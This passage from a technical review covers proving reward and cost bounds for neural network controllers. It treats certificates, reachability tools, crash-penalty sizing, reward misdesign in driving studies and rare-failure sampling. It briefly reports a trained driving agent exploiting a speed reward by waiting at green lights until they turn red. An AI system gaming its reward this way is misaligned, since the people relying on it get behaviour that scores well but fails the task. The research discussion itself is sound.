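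In Calafiore and El Ghaoui's example, the plant is $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, each step costs $x_k^2 + 0.05u_k^2$, and the controller has two hidden neurons. The certified bound on the total cost is $1.3006\,x_0^2$, 21 per cent above the exact value of $1.0744\,x_0^2$. The exact cost is quadratic, so the gap must come from the treatment of the neurons and not from the shape of $V$. If no certificate exists for a trained controller, they suggest retraining it with a penalty for violating the condition, but they do not guarantee that this will work.

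*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) handles nonlinear plants in continuous time. A network $\hat V$ learns to approximate the lowest achievable cost, and the controller computes its command from the slope of $\hat V$. If $\hat V$ were exact, it would fall exactly as fast as cost accumulates. A verifier proves that the error in this rate is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the part of the cost rate that depends on the state. Integrating along a run from the starting state $x_0$ then shows that the controller's total cost is at most $\hat V(x_0)/(1-\varepsilon)$.

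For an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a network of 400 neurons, Liu verified $\varepsilon = 0.00022$ in 132 seconds. The true cost is therefore at most 0.022 per cent above $\hat V$. With 800 neurons, $\varepsilon$ fell to 0.00014 but verification took 654 seconds. Liu notes that the check remains difficult in higher dimensions.

The error has to be small relative to the cost. Liu gives an example in which the error never exceeds an arbitrarily small limit but adds up to infinity as the state approaches its target. The same issue affects tools built for stability. In one example, Li and colleagues check that a function $V$ falls by at least a tenth of its value at each step, with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ to avoid numerical trouble near the target. If the system stays in the region they check, this proves that the sum of $0.1\,V(x_k)$ over $N$ steps is at most $V(x_0) + 10^{-6}N$.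 The extra term is negligible for 1,000 steps, but it grows with $N$, so the check gives no bound over an infinite horizon.

Otherwise, changing a stability check into a cost check only requires adding $c(x)$ to the expression that the tool must prove is not positive.

Two other papers from September 2026 give different kinds of guarantees about cost or reward. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) compares a learned controller's cost with the optimal cost for linear plants. Its guarantee comes from test runs and a Clopper–Pearson limit, so it holds with some confidence for random starts but not for every start. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds the exponential utility of the total reward, a measure that gives bad episodes extra weight, when an adversary can alter the observed states.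 Training controllers to avoid risk generally improved these bounds, but too much risk aversion made them worse.

Several other methods certify that a system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) proves such claims with probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. It uses a loop like that of Zhi and colleagues, but calculates tighter Lipschitz constants and refines the grid only where this could help. Both improvements would probably speed up the search for reward martingales too.

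*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, choosing a reward so that a controller's value function becomes a certificate for a temporal logic property. The method is tested on small grid worlds. The result shows that the property holds with probability 1, but it does not show how much reward the controller collects. Still, the approach suggests that the approximate value function many training methods already produce is an obvious candidate for a cost certificate.

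Two further papers, *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) and *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), certify contraction, meaning that any two runs of the system approach each other at a known rate. Neither certifies a cost bound, but a contraction rate can imply one. If the distance to the target after $k$ steps is at most $M\rho^k|x_0|$ with $\rho < 1$, then the sum of squared distances is at most $M^2x_0^2/(1-\rho^2)$. With $M = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this bound is $\tfrac43 x_0^2$, the exact cost in the halving example. With an overshoot factor $M$ of 3, the bound is nine times larger.

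### Certificate or reward variable?

Certificates are most attractive for long horizons. The check covers one step, so it takes no longer for a million steps than for ten, while a reachability tool has to follow every step. The check can also prove bounds for runs that never end.

The condition must hold throughout a region that the system never leaves, not just along the runs from the initial set, and this limits the number of state variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains certificates for reaching a goal safely, reports that its guarantees over the whole region are limited to five dimensions. A version based on sampling reached ten, but with a weaker guarantee. In comparison, CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor by following only the states reachable from a small initial set.

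Neither approach always gives the tighter bound. A reachability tool loses accuracy when it encloses sets, and a certificate loses accuracy wherever $V$ falls by more than the cost. The designer can make the certificate more accurate by training $V$ further, as Zhi and colleagues do with a tightness term in their loss.

A state where a certificate check fails is a counterexample to the candidate certificate, not to the bound. Refuting the bound requires a run that violates it. In the halving example, $V(x) = x^2$ fails the check everywhere except at zero, even though the total cost is finite and $\tfrac43 x^2$ would have passed.

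If the search finds no certificate, the bound may still be true. For a deterministic system with non-negative costs and a finite total, a certificate always exists, because the true future cost, as a function of the state, is itself a certificate. But this function may jump where the controller switches commands, and a smooth network has to stay above it on both sides of the jump. A failed search also gives no weaker bound, whereas a reachability analysis that fails to prove a return of at least 90 may still prove a return of at least 70.

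A tool can also combine the two methods by following the augmented system for $N$ steps and using a certificate for the rest. The total cost is then at most the largest reachable value of $z_N + V(x_N)$. The certificate has to hold only in a region around the target that contains every state reachable at step $N$ and that the system never leaves afterwards. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* uses the same sum for a controller that hands over to the optimal one partway through. Its certificate for the remaining steps is exact, because the optimal future cost of a linear plant with quadratic costs has a known formula.

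## What does a proved reward bound guarantee?

A proof that the return is at least 90 covers every run of the model from the initial set, under every disturbance the model allows. The proof alone doesn't show that the controller is safe, that it does what people want, or that it will perform as well on a real machine. Each of those conclusions needs further assumptions, some of which the user can check.

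### When a reward bound rules out a crash

Suppose no run can return more than $M$, and a crash takes at least $p$ points off that maximum. A run with a crash then returns at most $M - p$, so a proved lower bound $\theta$ rules out crashes if

$$p > M - \theta$$

With $M = 100$ and $\theta = 90$, a penalty of 5 is too small, because an otherwise perfect run could crash once and return 95, or twice and return exactly 90. A penalty of 15 is enough, because even one crash would leave at most 85.

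$M$ can be lower than the nominal maximum. If a tool proves that this controller never earns more than 93 before crash penalties, then $M$ can be 93, and a penalty of 5 is enough.

Published reward functions can have very small penalties. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) train a simulated car that earns up to 1 point for each per cent of its route, for a maximum of 100. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. A proved return of at least 90 would therefore still allow a collision anywhere in the last 9 per cent of the route, and only a bound above 99 would rule out all collisions. Driving off the road ends the episode with no further penalty, so a car that does so just before its destination can receive a return of almost 100.

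Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that the car doesn't learn to avoid driving early in training. But the user can verify the controller against a different reward than in training, for example one with a collision penalty of 50. To prove a bound of 90, the tool would then have to prove that no collision is reachable, because a collision would subtract 50 points. It is then simpler to state "no collision" as a separate property.

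There are theoretical results on how large a penalty has to be, but they concern optimal controllers. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe and that larger penalties do no harm, although it is often impossible to compute the smallest one that works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that costs $C$ at every later step. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to the trap within $H$ steps, then comparing the best unsafe return with the worst safe one gives

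$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

A controller with a proved return of 90 may be far from optimal, so neither result shows that it is safe.

A bound on the expected return says much less about crashes. If every crash costs at least $p$, the expected return is at most $M - p\,P(\text{crash})$, and therefore

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \frac{M - \theta}{p}$$

Under a worst-case bound, a penalty of 15 excluded crashes, but now it only limits their probability to two thirds. Limiting that probability to 1 per cent would require a penalty of 1,000.

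### One number or separate requirements

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their objections is that a penalty sets no level that the system must meet, so someone can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. Their paper is about training, but the objection also applies to verification. If a designer lowers the crash penalty from 15 to 5, the claim is still "a return of at least 90", but it no longer excludes crashes. The claim "no run reaches a crash" means the same thing whatever the penalty.

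The case for a single number is that people accept trade-offs. Separate limits on time and fuel would reject a trip that arrives half an hour early but uses slightly too much fuel. A strict rule against crossing the lane marking would forbid swerving around a pedestrian, so Jaeger and colleagues let their car break softer rules to avoid a collision. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

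*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests expressing every outcome of a drive in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. With a penalty of that size, a useful worst-case bound on the value of an ordinary trip would automatically rule out fatal crashes, because $M - \theta$ would be far less than 11.6 million. The bound might not rule out a scraped bumper, but most people would accept a small risk of that for some other benefit.

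So a single number works well for outcomes that people would trade against one another, if the weights are right. A separate safety property is necessary when the penalty is no larger than $M - \theta$, or when the proof bounds only the expected return and the crash must never happen. It is also better when nobody can justify a particular value for $p$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes an intermediate option for driving by ranking the objectives instead of adding them up, because a sum loses their relative order.

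### Whether the reward measures the right thing

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash the higher return. Under those seven reward functions, the crash satisfies any lower bound on return that the parked car satisfies.

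They then calculated, for each reward function, how often a car could crash before staying parked would have a higher average return than driving. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash halfway returns −50. One success then offsets two crashes, so driving has the higher average return as long as the car covers more than 10 kilometres per crash. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving would still beat staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

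This is strong evidence about the rewards that researchers wrote for simulators up to about 2020, but not about commercial vehicles. One of the nine comes from a racing game, and a mild penalty can be deliberate, to help the controller learn. Still, eight sets of authors explained how they designed their rewards, and all described trial and error. They adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably, which gives no assurance that a different controller with a high return will do the same.

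Even a sensible-looking reward can favour the wrong controller. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines to start the others. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, both cars average 0.5. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes, but a worst-case bound favours the first because it scores 0.5 on every trip, while the second scores 0 on the trips it doesn't start.

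Jaeger and colleagues found a loophole in a popular driving reward based on how closely the car matches a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed without any risk of collision. In some training runs the car learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again. A proof that this car earns a high return could be correct even though the car fails to go at green lights.

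Shi and Knox (2026) report in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error. They propose that the designer instead list the basic objectives, choose measurable quantities to represent them, and set the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. The measurable quantities can still represent the objectives poorly. In one of their examples, peak acceleration or jerk stands in for collisions, but knocking over a pedestrian at low speed might barely affect either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses people's preferences to correct it.

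Shi and Knox's method produces a range of weights consistent with all the answers. For any one run, the return is linear in the weights, so its lowest value over a polytope (a region with flat sides) occurs at a corner. If a verifier proves a return of at least 90 with the weights at each corner, the bound holds for every set of weights in the region.

### A verified controller outside its initial set

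*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tests a verified Mountain Car controller slightly outside the conditions its proof covers. The proof, by Ivanov and colleagues, guarantees a return of at least 90 for starting positions between −0.59 and −0.4. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues drew starting positions uniformly from this range, but also gave the car a random starting velocity from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $10^{-4}$. The return was 90 or less in about 800 of 50 million simulations, a frequency of $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

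This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only cars that start at rest. A normally distributed velocity is almost never exactly zero, so practically all of the 50 million runs started outside the initial set. The change is also larger than the variance suggests, because the standard deviation is 0.01, which is a seventh of the car's top speed in the model and about what seven steps of full thrust would add without gravity.

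A correct verifier would find the bound false for the larger initial set whether half of all starts failed or, as in the simulations, about one in 62,500 did. Sinha and colleagues argue that this frequency matters more than a yes-or-no answer in settings such as city traffic, where it is trivial to show that some failure exists.

Controllers with similar average returns can carry different risks, as with the nimble and sluggish drone controllers. Sinha and colleagues compared two trained agents on a car racing task with random tracks. Over 2 million trials each, the agents had average returns of 903 and 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. But the agent with the slightly higher average had a return of 150 or less in about 25 trials per million, compared with 9.5 per million for the other.

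Simple simulation needs a very large number of runs to measure such rare events. A hundred test runs of the Mountain Car controller would have had a 0.16 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Neural bridge sampling, introduced by Sinha and colleagues, reaches the failures in stages. It begins with 1,000 random starts and shifts them towards lower returns, using the gradient of the return with respect to the start. Each stage makes failures roughly three times as common, and the method estimates the ratio between each stage and the next. Multiplying these ratios by the share of failures in the last stage gives the original failure probability. A neural network transforms the samples so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.

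For Mountain Car, this took ten stages and 101,000 simulations. The typical error was about 31 per cent of the true rate, compared with 49 per cent for simple simulation with the same budget, although these figures come from only ten trials. The advantage was much larger for a simulated rocket landing in random gusts, where the error was about 10 per cent, compared with 105 per cent for simple simulation.

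The failure rate, like any sampled result, depends on the distribution of starting states. Sinha and colleagues assume this distribution is known and warn that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence. For example, doubling the spread of starting velocities could change the rate greatly.

### Choosing what to prove

The most direct response to the Mountain Car result is to enlarge the initial set. Starting velocities follow a normal distribution, which has no limits, so the user has to choose a range. A range of ±0.04, or four standard deviations, omits about $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ of the starts, which is four times the measured failure rate. A range of ±0.05 omits fewer than one in a million.

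The bound of 90 is false somewhere in this larger set, so the tool has to divide the set and verify the pieces separately. If the verified pieces contain 99.99 per cent of the probability, the chance that an episode returns less than 90 is at most 1 in 10,000. This limit depends on the assumed distribution but has no sampling error. Dividing the velocities into 20 ranges and the positions into 12 would give 240 pieces. Verifying them would take about two hours at the improved Verisig's typical half-minute per piece, if they were no harder than the originals.

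The user can treat errors in the equations of motion as a disturbance. If the real system never differs from the model by more than $\bar\varepsilon$ in one step, a proof that allows every disturbance up to that size also applies to the real system. The limit has to hold in every state the analysis covers, even those where nobody has taken measurements. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* likewise assumes that its enclosures of the dynamics contain every trajectory the true system could take. A larger $\bar\varepsilon$ accounts for more real systems but loosens the computed bound.

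The reward variable also needs an error allowance if the reward is a physical quantity that the model only estimates. For example, if the estimate can be off by up to 0.01 points per step, a user who wants a real return of at least 90 over 100 steps has to prove a return of at least 91 in the model.

One analysis can cover both safety and reward, but *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats them separately. It trains controllers for a high reward and proves that no run from the initial set becomes unsafe in the first $K$ steps, for instance while a drone passes a series of obstacles. The reward is only measured in test runs. The proofs treat a neural network as the exact dynamics, so a claim about a real drone would need an error limit like $\bar\varepsilon$.

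With a reward variable in the same model, one reachability computation could establish both

$$x_k \notin \mathcal{U} \ \text{ for every } k \le N \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_N \ge 90$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states. In continuous time, the tool also has to check the states between control steps. It makes sense to prove the safety condition first. Once the tool has shown that no run crashes, the user can remove the crash penalty from the reward, and with it a jump that could have widened the range of $z$. Both results then hold for the same starting states, disturbances and horizon. If they came from separate models, the combined claim would cover only the cases that both proofs include.
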